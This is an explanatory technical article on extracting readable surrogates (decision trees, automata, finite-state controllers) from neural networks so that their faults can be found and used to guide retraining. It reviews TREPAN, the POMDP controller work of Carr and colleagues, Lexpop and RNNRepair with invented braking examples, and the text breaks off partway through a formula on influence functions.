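# Using symbolic surrogates to target the corrective retraining of neural networks

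## Symbolic surrogates and the retraining loop

A neural network computes its outputs from a large number of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. An engineer can seldom predict from the weights what the network will do with an unfamiliar input. A symbolic surrogate is a readable model (an automaton, a decision tree, a set of rules or a short program) that researchers build to stand in for a network or to describe when it fails. Most of them want to explain the network. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) gives the usual definition of a surrogate as an interpretable model that approximates a complex one. It also expresses the usual hope that people can interpret the surrogate in place of the original if the two are similar enough.

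A less common use of symbolic surrogates is to help repair the network. If someone can find the conditions under which the surrogate misbehaves, those conditions can guide the choice of data for further training of the network, which is called targeted retraining. This can reduce the number of examples needed, since a network that already handles most situations probably gains little from more examples of them. However, the problems are found in the surrogate, which may behave differently from the network being retrained.

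### A braking network and three readable models of it

Take an invented network that controls a vehicle's brake. Ten times a second it receives the speed (up to 30 metres per second), the gap in metres to the obstacle ahead, and whether the road is wet, and it outputs "brake" or "no brake". Building a surrogate from a trained network, either by querying it or by grouping its internal states, goes by the name of extraction. Extraction might yield this decision tree:

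```
speed above 20?
  yes: road wet?
         yes: gap under 120?   yes: brake   no: no brake
         no:  gap under 60?    yes: brake   no: no brake
  no:  gap under 25?           yes: brake   no: no brake
```

Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule, as *ReasonX* (2026) notes. The last path here is the rule IF speed is at most 20 AND the gap is at least 25 THEN no brake. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, identify a drawback of trees and another of free-standing rules. The rules in a tree must share their first conditions, so a tree that imitates a complicated model grows deep. Free-standing rules are more flexible, but a long list of them has no structure to help a reader compare them.

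A program can do arithmetic, which suits braking, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed and a tree can only approximate that in steps:

```
def brake(speed, gap, wet):
    distance = speed**2 / 16
    if wet and speed > 20:
        distance = 2 * distance
    return gap < distance
```

An automaton suits a network with memory, such as a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one input to the next. It consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each input symbol. Suppose a second braking network receives only a stream of sensor readings, each "clear" or "near". Its automaton, starting in "cruise", might be:

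| State | Output | Next state on "clear" | Next state on "near" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cruise | no brake | cruise | alert |
| alert | no brake | cruise | braking |
| braking | brake | cruise | braking |

Finding a fault in any of these requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Suppose the first network's specification is that the vehicle must brake whenever the gap is shorter than its stopping distance, which is speed²/16 on a dry road and speed²/8 on a wet one. A path in the tree that ends in "no brake" is faulty if its conditions can hold while the specification requires braking. The two fast paths pass this test, because even at 30 metres per second the vehicle needs 112.5 metres to stop on a wet road and 56.25 on a dry one, which are below the thresholds of 120 and 60. The slow path passes on dry roads but fails on wet ones. At 18 metres per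 second on a wet road with a gap of 30 metres, the tree's output is "no brake", but the vehicle needs 40.5 metres to stop. This is a counterexample, meaning an input, state or run that violates the specification. The tree also gives the whole region around it, which covers wet roads, speeds between about 14 and 20 metres per second, and gaps from 25 metres up to the stopping distance.

Model checking does the same job for automata and other finite models. A model checker is an algorithm that decides whether a model satisfies a specification and, if not, can show where it fails. Suppose the specification requires the second network to keep the brake on, once braking has begun, until two "clear" readings arrive in a row. The checker pairs each state with the information needed to test this, here the number of "clear" readings since the last "near", and follows every transition from the start.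 There are finitely many pairs, so it eventually reaches a forbidden one or runs out of new ones. In this example it soon reaches a forbidden pair, because the run "near, near, clear" ends in "cruise", with the brake off after only one "clear" reading.

### How well the surrogate matches the network

Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution D, on which surrogate g and network h give the same output:

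fidelity(g, h; D) = probability that g(x) = h(x), for x drawn from D.

In practice, people estimate fidelity by counting agreements on a sample. The result depends a good deal on the input distribution D. Suppose the tree above matches the braking network everywhere except at low speed on wet roads, where the two disagree half the time. If those conditions make up 2% of driving, fidelity is 99%. In a rainy city where they make up 40%, it is 80%.

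Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found such a drop in real data. The surrogate was a linear formula imitating a network that predicts Californian house prices. Fidelity was measured as R², the proportion of variation in the network's output that the formula reproduces. Training used only the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity was about 0.65 there and 0.289 among the lowest-income tenth. An average also hides differences within one distribution, so it helps to give each leaf of a tree its own fidelity, as *ReasonX* does. A fault found in a leaf with a fidelity of 0.6 deserves more suspicion than one in a leaf at 0.99.

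Building a surrogate involves trading fidelity to the original model against simplicity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) formulates the task as choosing g from a class of readable models to minimise L(g, h) + λR(g), where L measures disagreement with the original model h, R measures the complexity of g, and λ sets how heavily complexity is penalised. Most surrogates accept some disagreement in exchange for simplicity. Some methods require exact agreement everywhere, but this quickly becomes computationally demanding. Even deciding whether one decision tree is equivalent to a given collection of trees is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

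Fidelity measures a surrogate's agreement with the network, not its correctness, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats every mistake the network makes. *Bias Inheritance in Neural-Symbolic Discovery of Constitutive Closures Under Function-Class Mismatch* (2026) reports this effect when networks that had learned physical relationships were compressed into equations. The ratio of the equations' error to the networks' error stayed near one. This is a drawback for recovering the true physics but desirable for finding the network's faults.

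### Extraction by queries: TREPAN

The classic method of extracting a tree from a trained network is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). Recent papers such as *CORTEX* (2025) still name it as a predecessor. TREPAN treats extraction as an ordinary learning problem, except that the function to be learned is the network's own, so the network can serve as an "oracle" that labels any made-up input.

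TREPAN starts by running the network on its training examples and replacing their labels with the network's outputs. If a human driver marked a situation "brake" and the network outputs "no brake", TREPAN relabels the example "no brake". At this point the tree is a single leaf.

The algorithm then repeatedly picks a leaf and splits it. It picks the leaf n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

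where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which tree and network agree. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs with a fidelity of 0.95 scores 0.02. A leaf that receives only 10%, with a fidelity of 0.6, scores 0.04 and goes first.

An ordinary tree learner would choose the split from the training examples that reach that leaf, and deep in a tree there are few left. TREPAN generates more by collecting the conditions on the path so far (speed at most 20, say), drawing random feature values that satisfy them from a model of the training data, and running the network on the results. The 1996 experiments used at least 1,000 instances to choose each split. TREPAN looks for the yes-or-no test that best separates the network's "brake" outputs from the rest, then tries to extend it into an m-of-n test, which is true when at least m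 of n listed conditions hold. An example is "at least two of wet road, speed above 20, and gap under 40".

The split creates new leaves. Each remains a leaf permanently if further queries make it very likely that the network gives the same answer for all inputs that reach it. Otherwise, it joins the queue. Growth ends when the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in these experiments.

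The networks were tiny by present standards, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units. On four tasks, the surrogate trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. They were also more accurate than trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data, though the difference was not statistically significant on one of the tasks, which involved DNA. On heart disease, the surrogate tree was 81.8% accurate, compared with 71.0% for the C4.5 tree and 84.5% for the network. So the networks had learned patterns that a tree could express but that C4.5 had not found from the data alone.

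*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996), the thesis that develops TREPAN, shows that fidelity depends heavily on where the queries come from. When TREPAN drew its queries uniformly from all possible inputs, fidelity fell in three of six tasks. But in one of those three, a telephone task, TREPAN did better with no invented queries. The features in that task depend on one another, so drawing each more or less separately produced misleading samples. The braking network could have the same problem, since separate draws would pair motorway speeds with two-metre gaps far more often than they occur together in traffic.

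The thesis also applied TREPAN to a policy, a rule for choosing an action from what an agent has observed. The policy was a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with four internal nodes matched the network's choices in 89.4% of states under the traffic pattern it had been built from, and in 90.8% and 91.9% under two others. Fidelity held up here, whereas it collapsed in Eshbaugh's work. The disagreements clustered in states where the network assigned nearly equal values to stopping and continuing.

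For automata, queries take a slightly different form. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a learning algorithm called L\*, which builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: does the network accept this string, and is this automaton equivalent to the network? Nobody can answer the second exactly, so they approximated it by comparing the proposed automaton with a coarse map of the network's internal states. (Their "counterexample" is a string on which automaton and network disagree, which is not the same thing as a violation of a specification.)

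### The loop, and where the right answers come from

Put together, the pieces make a cycle:

1. Extract a surrogate from the trained network.
2. Search the surrogate for counterexamples to the specification. For the braking tree this yields the wet-road region.
3. Run the network itself on inputs from that region. If it brakes there after all, the counterexample is spurious, a fault of the surrogate alone.
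4. Where the network does fail, attach correct labels to the inputs and add them to the training data.
5. Retrain the network.
6. Extract a new surrogate and search again, because the old one describes a network that no longer exists.

The third step is easy to skip but important. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, their method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net" as an address. Random sampling found no such string in 400 seconds. The extraction itself failed, as the last automaton that L\* proposed had 134 states and close to random accuracy on the training strings. The errors it led to were still real, because the method ran each candidate string through the network. Even a poor surrogate can therefore help find errors, provided its candidates are checked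 in this way.

Most of the work is in the fourth step, because a counterexample shows that an output is wrong but does not by itself supply the correct one. TREPAN's queries cannot supply it either, because their labels are the network's own outputs, and training on those would teach the network to do what it already does.

Sometimes the specification determines the correct labels. The braking rule demands "brake" in the wet-road region, so every input there has a known label. Weiss and colleagues could also label any input, because they had written the definition of an email address themselves. People who already have a correct rule usually train a network because the rule is partial. The braking rule covers when the vehicle must brake, and the network has to learn everything else, including comfort and traffic.

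Other specifications forbid an outcome without identifying the mistake that led to it. "Never collide" is violated at the moment of impact, although the right action was due, say, two seconds earlier. The labels then have to come from a human expert, a simulator that has the true state of the scene, or a slower and more reliable program. *Staying on the Attractor* (2026), a recent physics paper, uses such a program, a numerical solver, to fine-tune a network that predicts turbulent flow step by step. The solver supplies the correct continuation from states where the network's predictions go astray, including states the network reaches by running on its own output. Fine-tuned on states from all the paper's sources, the network ran for 721 steps before failing by the stricter of the paper's criteria; without the states from its own runs, it lasted 54. The paper calls the network itself a "surrogate"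 because it stands in for the solver. No symbolic model was involved, so the result supports only the second half of the loop, but it suggests that the choice of states can matter greatly when good labels are available.

### Three different things called a surrogate

The braking tree predicts what the network will output for any input, whether that output is right or wrong, so the proper test of the tree is its fidelity to the network.

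A model of the network's errors predicts only whether the network will be wrong. In symbolic form it is a failure rule, a condition on readable features under which the network errs unusually often, such as "wet road, speed between 14 and 20, gap between 25 and 50". This rule does not describe what the network does on a dry motorway. Building an error model requires a record of the network's successes and failures, whereas one can extract a behaviour model without knowing the right answers. *DreamTest* (2026) builds an error model from the training logs of a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and reward. Where these logs exist, training the surrogate needs no further simulation. The surrogate takes the settings of a test scenario and returns a failure score between 0 and 1. It can rank scenarios for testing, but it is itself a neural network and so provides no readable failure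 rule.

The third object is a replacement, which takes over some or all of the network's work. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrids that use a readable model inside a defined region and the network everywhere else. An engineer could use the stopping-distance formula for wet roads instead of retraining the network. A replacement should be tested against the task rather than the network, because fidelity is a bad guide to whether it is right. In Eshbaugh's test on medical insurance costs, a linear formula that imitated the network had a fidelity of 0.92 but explained only 67% of the variation in the actual costs, while a linear formula fitted directly to the data explained 78%. TREPAN's trees, however, beat their directly trained rivals, so imitation is not always the worse way to build a replacement.

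### Rule refinement in the 1990s

Passing knowledge back and forth between rules and networks predates the retraining loop. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) translated an expert's incomplete or partly wrong rules into the structure and starting weights of a network, trained the network on examples, and then extracted rules again, in forms such as "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A". They warned that extracted rules of any reasonable size will sometimes fire when the network does not and sometimes fail to fire when it does. *Extraction, Insertion and Refinement of Symbolic Rules*, by Giles and Omlin, took up the same three operations for recurrent networks. In *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) tested a network on a known grammar by inserting rules, some of them wrong. The automaton they extracted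 after training showed that the network had kept the correct rules and repaired the wrong ones.

This work trained networks to correct rules, whereas the retraining loop uses rules to correct a network. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, did suggest a repeated cycle of rule insertion, training and extraction, in which the extracted rules would control the network's growth. To extract rules, they grouped the network's internal states into regions by dividing each neuron's output range into equal intervals. They then treated each region the network visited as a state, recorded the transitions, and merged states that behaved alike.

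One of their results shows a problem with finding faults this way. With 1,000 training strings, their networks misclassified on average 4.59% of random test strings 1,000 symbols long, because the internal states drifted as the strings grew. The smallest automata consistent with the training data, extracted from the same networks, misclassified only 0.02%. These automata modeled the grammar so well that they correctly classified nearly every string the networks got wrong, so searching them for errors would have missed almost all of the networks' errors.

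## Finite-state controllers extracted from recurrent policies

Omlin and Giles extracted automata from networks that classify strings, where each output is right or wrong by itself, but whether a recurrent policy's action is a mistake depends on what the environment does next. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) presents a retraining loop for such policies. The loop extracts a small automaton from the network, checks it together with a model of the environment, and generates more training data from the states in which the automaton does badly. An earlier form of the method, in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), used hand-designed memory for the automaton. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision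 Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) gives the fullest account of the method.

### Acting on partial information

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an environment. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and an observation O(s) that the agent receives in state s. Different states can produce the same observation. For example, when the braking vehicle approaches a parked lorry that may hide a pedestrian, the states with and without a pedestrian produce the same sensor reading.

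Memory can partly make up for this, since a pedestrian who walked behind the lorry three seconds ago is probably still there. But the best policy may need unlimited memory, and finding it over an unlimited horizon is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Evaluating a given finite-memory policy takes only polynomial time. Carr and colleagues therefore used a recurrent network to find a policy and a model checker to evaluate it.

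A recurrent network keeps its memory as a list of real numbers, which can take infinitely many values, but the checker needs a finite model. The surrogate is therefore a finite-state controller, an automaton whose states are called memory nodes. Unlike the braking automaton, it can choose its actions at random, using a table that gives the probability of each action for every combination of memory node and observation.

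The 2020 paper illustrates this with an environment of five states. The agent starts, with equal probability, in one of three states that all look "blue", and can go "up" or "down". The specification requires it to reach a goal state with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one node must treat every blue state alike. If it always goes up, it reaches the goal from only one of the three starting states, so its success probability is 1/3. A controller with two nodes can meet the specification by going up, switching node, going down, and switching back.

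### The quantized bottleneck

Carr and colleagues turned the network's memory into nodes by adapting a technique from *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018). The technique uses an autoencoder, a pair of small networks in which an encoder compresses its input and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the original. Here the compressed form has B units, each rounded to −1, 0 or 1, so it can take at most 3^B values, or 27 with three units.

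Koul and colleagues first ran the trained policy and recorded its internal states, then trained the autoencoder to reproduce them. Because an ordinary tanh unit is steep around zero and rarely settles on the middle value, they replaced it with 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat there. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop gradient-based training, so they computed gradients as if the rounding step were absent.

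They then inserted the autoencoder into the recurrent network's loop, so that the memory passed through the rounded code at every step. The reconstruction is imperfect, which can change the network's behavior, so they could fine-tune the modified network to match the original's action probabilities. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) points out that this conversion does not depend on how the network learned its policy.

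The results on Atari games were mixed. For Pong, a machine with three states and ten observation symbols matched the network's perfect score of 21. For Breakout, the network scored 773 and the best extracted machine only 423, even after fine-tuning. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to a rare situation in which the player has cleared the first board and must press the fire button to continue. The network pressed it, but the extracted machine waited until the game timed out. Someone checking the machine against the specification "always restart after clearing a board" would have found a spurious counterexample. The autoencoder had learned to reconstruct common internal states well but this rare one badly, which is worrying for safety work because dangerous situations are often rare too.

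Carr and colleagues needed to quantize only the memory, since their environments already had finitely many observations. They ran the modified network in a simulation of the POMDP and recorded, at each step, the current code, the action, the next observation and the next code. Each distinct code that appeared became a memory node, so the controller usually has far fewer than 3^B nodes. They filled in the table of memory updates from the recorded transitions, and the table of actions by querying the network's output layer for each node and observation. As with Koul's machines, the transitions come from recorded runs, so the controller has none for situations that the simulations missed.

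### Checking the controller in its environment

One can tell little about safety from the controller alone, because whether an action such as "go up" is safe depends on where it leads. Carr and colleagues therefore combined the controller with the POMDP. Each state of the combined system is a pair (n, s), where n is the controller's memory node and s is the state of the environment. The controller determines the probability of each action, and the POMDP determines the probabilities of its outcomes. No choices remain, so the combined system is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities.

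For a reachability specification such as the one above, let x(n, s) be the probability of eventually reaching the goal from (n, s). It equals 1 at the goal and 0 wherever the goal is out of reach. Everywhere else

x(n, s) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × (probability of action a in node n given O(s)) × x(n′, s′),

where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′, and n′ is the next memory node. This is a system of linear equations, which a model checker can solve for very large chains. More complicated requirements, such as visiting two places alternately forever while avoiding obstacles, need an extra automaton to keep track of progress, but end in the same kind of calculation.

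The equations give a success probability for every pair, which makes the check useful for retraining. Carr and colleagues call a state critical if its probability falls on the wrong side of a threshold, and the set of critical pairs serves as the counterexample. In the five-state example with the "always up" controller, this set contains the two starting states from which going up never leads to the goal. A state can be critical because the controller chooses a faulty action there, but also because an earlier mistake has made success impossible or because no policy could have succeeded from there. In the last two cases, extra training on the state would not help much.

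Model checking takes little time. On a navigation problem that took 312 seconds in all, it took about 2 seconds, compared with 206 for training and retraining the network and 80 for extracting and applying the controller. However, model checking requires a complete, finite model of the environment with known probabilities.

### More memory or more data

A controller's failure has two obvious explanations. The network may have learned a good policy that needs more memory nodes than the controller has, in which case the remedy is to increase B and extract again. Or the network may not have learned what to do in the critical states, in which case it needs more training.

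Carr and colleagues chose between these by measuring how random the controller's decisions are in the critical pairs. For a probability distribution μ over the available actions A, they used the entropy

H(μ) = −Σ μ(a) log μ(a),

with the logarithm taken to base |A|, the number of actions. This gives 0 when one action has probability 1, and 1 when all actions are equally likely. They averaged H over the critical pairs and compared the result with a threshold η. Above η, they retrained the network, on the reasoning that a near-uniform choice in a situation that matters suggests a network extrapolating from inputs it has not seen. At or below η, they added memory.

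In the five-state example, the controller chooses "up" with probability 1 in both critical pairs, so the average entropy is 0. This is below the threshold η = 0.5, so the procedure adds a memory node. The new controller can alternate between "up" and "down", and it satisfies the specification.

The workflow outline in the 2020 paper reverses this rule, with more memory for high entropy and more data for low entropy. The introduction, the detailed description in section 5 and the worked example all support the rule as given above, so the outline is probably a mistake. The version that Carr and colleagues published in conference proceedings keeps the reversed outline and also has the wrong inequality sign in section 5, in the condition for adding memory. The 2021 article states the rule consistently.

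Even when stated correctly, the test is a rough heuristic, because entropy measures indecision rather than error. A network that assigns high probability to a wrong action in a critical state has low entropy, so the procedure adds memory that cannot help. In the 2021 version, the procedure retrains the network only once the controller reaches a maximum size. The entropy scale also depends on the number of actions. An agent that splits its probability evenly between two of four directions has an entropy of exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the example's threshold.

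High entropy is also ambiguous, because randomness can compensate for missing memory. An agent that cannot tell two situations apart may do best to vary its action, which is why Carr and colleagues chose randomized controllers in 2019. Their 2021 experiments give the test some support, since entropy fell as the network trained on more samples when the number of nodes was fixed. Larger controllers tended to make more arbitrary decisions than small ones when the network had seen little data, and less arbitrary ones when it had seen a lot. Entropy on those problems therefore varied with both training and memory, so insufficient training and insufficient memory are less separate as explanations of high entropy than the test requires.

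### Labels from a policy that can see everything

Like "never collide", the specification "reach the goal with probability 0.9" provides no labels for individual actions. Carr and colleagues obtained labels by temporarily removing the partial observability. If the agent could see the true state, the POMDP would become an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms solve efficiently even with millions of states. They computed a policy for this fully observable problem and simulated it from the critical states. At each step, they recorded what the agent would have observed and the action the full-state policy took. These pairs became the new training data.

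The method takes little compute and collects training data where the controller failed, but its labels depend on facts the agent cannot observe. In the lorry example, the full-state policy brakes only when there is a pedestrian, but the network receives the same sensor reading either way. If one run in fifty has a pedestrian, 2% of the labels for that reading are "brake", and the network learns to brake with a probability of about 2%. A sensible driver who cannot see behind the lorry slows down every time. Starting more runs from the critical states, those with a pedestrian, would raise the proportion of "brake" labels. The network might then become safer, but its caution would depend on how many runs the engineers chose to start there rather than on the actual risk.

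The 2021 article contains a small example of this, although Carr and colleagues use it only to explain how training works. In the five-state environment, the full-state policy reaches the goal by "up, down" from one blue state, by "down" from another and by "up" from the third. A network trained on one run from each state goes up with probability 0.67 and down with probability 0.33 at its first observation, whereas the successful two-node controller always goes up first. The label "down" is the quickest choice for an agent that knows its state, but an agent without that information can reach the goal without going down first.

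This also undermines the entropy test. A split of 0.67 to 0.33 between two actions has an entropy of about 0.92, well above 0.5, so the procedure would require more data. More runs from the same three starts would reproduce the split. Runs from only the two states that were critical under "always up" would add one "up" and one "down" for the same first observation, raising the entropy to 1.

Carr and colleagues used a partial remedy in their 2019 and 2021 papers. Before generating the new runs, they adjusted the labelling policy at critical observations with a linear program, an optimization problem that computers solve quickly. For each critical observation, the program finds a single distribution over actions that maximizes the lowest success probability among all the states that produce that observation. The success probabilities of the next states come from the previous round of model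 checking. Using one distribution per observation removes contradictions between states that look alike. But the program optimizes only one step ahead, and Carr and colleagues said that it guarantees nothing about the policy's overall behaviour.

Looking ahead one step also does not solve the problem of actions whose only purpose is to gather information. The standard test for these is RockSample, in which a rover on a grid earns rewards by drilling good rocks and can use a "check" action to get a noisy reading of whether a rock is good. The full state includes which rocks are good, so a policy given the full state gains nothing from checking and never does it. As a result, the "check" action never appeared in the 2019 training data, and the method did poorly. For the 2021 article, the researchers forced the agent to check the nearest rock from time to time, which they described as far from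 optimal. On the smallest version of the problem, the extracted controller earned 16.11, compared with 18.04 for a conventional solver. On the next size up, it earned 15.00, compared with 19.23. More counterexamples would not have fixed this, because the policy that supplied the labels never checks rocks.

### How close the controllers came to the optimum

The 2020 paper reports results on three families of grid problems. In Maze, the agent perceives only the walls next to it and has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. In Grid, it starts in a random cell and can recognise only the goal. In Navigation, it has to reach a target while avoiding fixed obstacles and one that moves at random, and is scored on its probability of success. Carr and colleagues ran ten rounds of retraining on each problem, whether or not the controller already satisfied a specification. They compared the results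 with their 2019 method and with two conventional solvers, PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP.

| Problem | States | Extracted controller | Hand-designed memory (2019 method) | Best solver value | Shortfall against solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(1), steps | 11 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 4.30 | 0.7% |
| Maze(2), steps | 14 | 5.34 | 5.31 | 5.23 | 2.1% |
| Maze(5), steps | 23 | 13.29 | 14.40 | 12.04 | 10.4% |
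| Maze(10), steps | 38 | 23.02 | 100.21 | out of memory | unknown |
| Grid(3), steps | 9 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.88 | 0.7% |
| Grid(4), steps | 16 | 4.20 | 4.32 | 4.13 | 1.7% |
| Grid(5), steps | 25 | 5.91 | 6.62 | 5.42 | 9.0% |
| Grid(25), steps | 625 | 35.32 | 531.05 | out of memory | unknown |
| Navigation(4), success | 256 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.1% |
| Navigation(20), success | 160,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 | out of memory or not applicable | unknown |

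Carr and colleagues claimed in their abstract that their method comes within 2% of the optimum. The table supports this for four of the seven problems where a comparison is possible. The gap is slightly over 2% on Maze(2) and much larger on Maze(5) and Grid(5). One possible source of the claim is PRISM-POMDP's figure of 13.00 for Maze(5), which is about 2% below 13.29. But the solver reported that figure as a bound, and SolvePOMDP found a policy that needs only 12.04 steps. The shortfall was largest on the biggest Maze and Grid problems with a reference value. Nobody knows how far the controllers are from the optimum on the larger ones, so the 2% figure should not be extended to them.

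The claims about scale are better supported. Both solvers ran out of memory on Maze(10), which has only 38 states. The 2021 version of the method handled a Navigation problem with about four million combined states, though it took 17 hours. For the largest grids, the researchers generated the training data on a smaller grid with the same observations and actions. Conventional solvers are better for very small problems. They solved Maze(1) in well under a second, while the extraction method took 80 seconds.

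On Maze(10) and Grid(25), extracting the memory structure from the network clearly worked better than designing it by hand. The advantage on Navigation is small and not entirely certain. For Navigation(10), the 2020 paper reports a success probability of 0.90, against 0.85 for the hand-designed memory. The 2021 article gives 0.85 for the extracted controller too, with an identical running time, and does not explain the change.

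### What the guarantee covers, and what retraining contributed

The model checker verifies the controller, not the network. Carr and colleagues said this explicitly in 2019, and the 2021 article repeats that the guarantees "do not directly carry over" to the network. When the procedure succeeds, it outputs the controller, which is a replacement in the sense of the previous section, and the network is a tool for finding it. Deploying the controller avoids the question of whether a fix reaches the network. Provable guarantees also concern the model and not the actual system, as Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) note in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, a survey which Carr and Topcu co-wrote. If the real obstacle moves differently from the one in the POMDP, a verified probability of 0.98 may be wrong even for the controller.

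None of the three papers reports the controller's fidelity to the network or the network's own success rate in the environment. The closest figure is the initial network's accuracy on its training data, which was between 0.84 and 0.90 on the Navigation problems. The procedure also never runs the original network from a critical state to see whether it fails there too. Some of the critical states that guided retraining may therefore have been artefacts of the bottleneck, like the machine that stopped playing Breakout. This may not matter much for building a good controller, since extra data about a state where the controller fails could still help the next one, but it matters a lot for finding and repairing a network's faults.

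The 2021 article plots the number of critical states and the success probability over ten rounds on three problems. Success rises as the number of critical states falls, with little improvement after the eighth round. Carr and colleagues took this as evidence that retraining on counterexample data is effective. But each round also gives the network more data and more training, and adjusts the labelling policy, so the results don't show whether it helped to start the new training runs from critical states. No version of the paper tests the same number of additional runs from randomly chosen states, which might have improved the network just as much.

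The researchers came closest to isolating the contribution of the counterexamples when they compared two ways of generating data. In one, they combined the POMDP with an automaton that tracks progress on the task, so that each counterexample also recorded which part of the task was unfinished. This raised success from 0.80 to 0.85 and from 0.89 to 0.91 on two small problems in which the agent moves back and forth over slippery ground. The researchers attribute the gains to the more detailed counterexamples. But the initial training data also came from the combined model, so the comparison does not isolate the counterexamples' contribution.

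### Reinforcement learning in place of full-state labels

The current successor is Lexpop, presented by Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, again including Jansen, in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They criticised the earlier method for training its networks on labels from policies that see the full state, and used reinforcement learning instead, so that the network learns while acting on its own observations. This removes the contradictory labels and lets an agent discover that looking behind the lorry is worthwhile. Adding one unit to the earlier bottleneck tripled the number of possible codes (3^B for B units), so they replaced it with a version that lets the engineer choose the number of memory nodes directly.

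Unlike the earlier papers, this one gives both the network's value and its controller's. On seven large problems, controllers with three memory nodes came close to their networks' values. One network reached its target with an estimated probability of 0.61 and its controller with a verified probability of 0.58, while the conventional solver Saynt achieved 0.40. Problems that reward gathering information may still be hard. On a large rock-sampling problem, Saynt scored −36.91 and the network −48.17, so the weakness there was in the network rather than the extraction.

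For a single environment, Lexpop trains the network, extracts a controller and verifies it, with no retraining. Retraining is used when the task is to find one policy that works in every environment in a family, which can contain thousands. Hudák and colleagues extract a controller, use a verification tool to find the environment where it performs worst, add that environment to the training set, continue training the network, and repeat. The counterexample is a whole environment instead of a set of states, but it serves the same purpose.

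They also ran the control that the earlier papers lack. On a drone problem with 3,200 possible environments, they compared adding the worst environment for the current controller to the training set with adding a random one. Random selection made training unstable and produced controllers with a much lower worst-case success probability. This is decent evidence that using a surrogate's failures to choose what to train on can work better than choosing at random. It does not show how much the network's own worst-case performance improved, because the researchers verified the controllers on all the environments but estimated the networks' performance only on those used for training.

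Another of their experiments suggests that the surrogate can become a poorer guide as the network improves. On a large obstacle-avoidance problem, the performance gap between the network and the controller widened as training progressed. The researchers trained a second copy of the network with the same extraction procedure but without restricting its memory to a few nodes. That copy performed as well as the original, so the limited memory was causing the loss. A growing share of the failures that the model checker finds would then belong to the controller alone, and retraining the network on them would target errors it doesn't make.

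## Tracing a recurrent network's errors to its training data

A surrogate can have faults that the network doesn't. A retraining method can avoid trying to fix these by starting from inputs that the network itself has misclassified, and using the surrogate only to decide which training data to add or correct. *RNNRepair* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2021) does this for recurrent networks that classify images and text. Its surrogate is a map of the network's hidden states that records which training samples passed through each part of the map.

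### From hidden states to recorded paths

Xie and colleagues ran every training sample through the trained network and collected its hidden states, the contents of its memory after each word. They then grouped similar ones with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of K bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud became one abstract state. (The quantized bottleneck of the previous section does the same job with a trained autoencoder.)

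With too few clusters, an abstract state groups together situations that the network treats differently. There is no correct clustering to compare against, so the researchers used the network's own outputs as a guide. The output layer can assign a class to any hidden state, even halfway through a sentence. An abstract state's confidence score for class i is the share of its hidden states that the output layer assigns to class i, and its stability is the largest of these scores. If 90 of a state's 100 hidden states give "positive" and 10 give "negative", its scores are 0.9 and 0.1 and its stability is 0.9. The researchers started with one cluster (K = 1) and increased K until the average stability reached a chosen threshold.

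Every input x₁, …, xₙ now has a trace q₀, x₁, q₁, …, xₙ, qₙ, which lists the abstract states the network visits and the words that lead from one to the next. The method uses the traces of the training samples to build a table whose entry I(q, w) is the set of samples in which the network read word w while in state q. The network reads images one row of pixels at a time, so groups of similar rows take the place of words.

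A coarse clustering may be good enough for this table, which only has to sort the training data by the situations they put the network in, whereas automata learned by queries have to imitate the network's outputs.

### Overlap as a stand-in for influence

Ideally, the influence of a training sample on an error would be the change in the error if someone removed the sample and trained the network again. This is far too expensive to do for every sample. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, approximate it from gradients. As Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, define it, the influence of training sample z′ on test input z is

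influence(z, z′) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z′),

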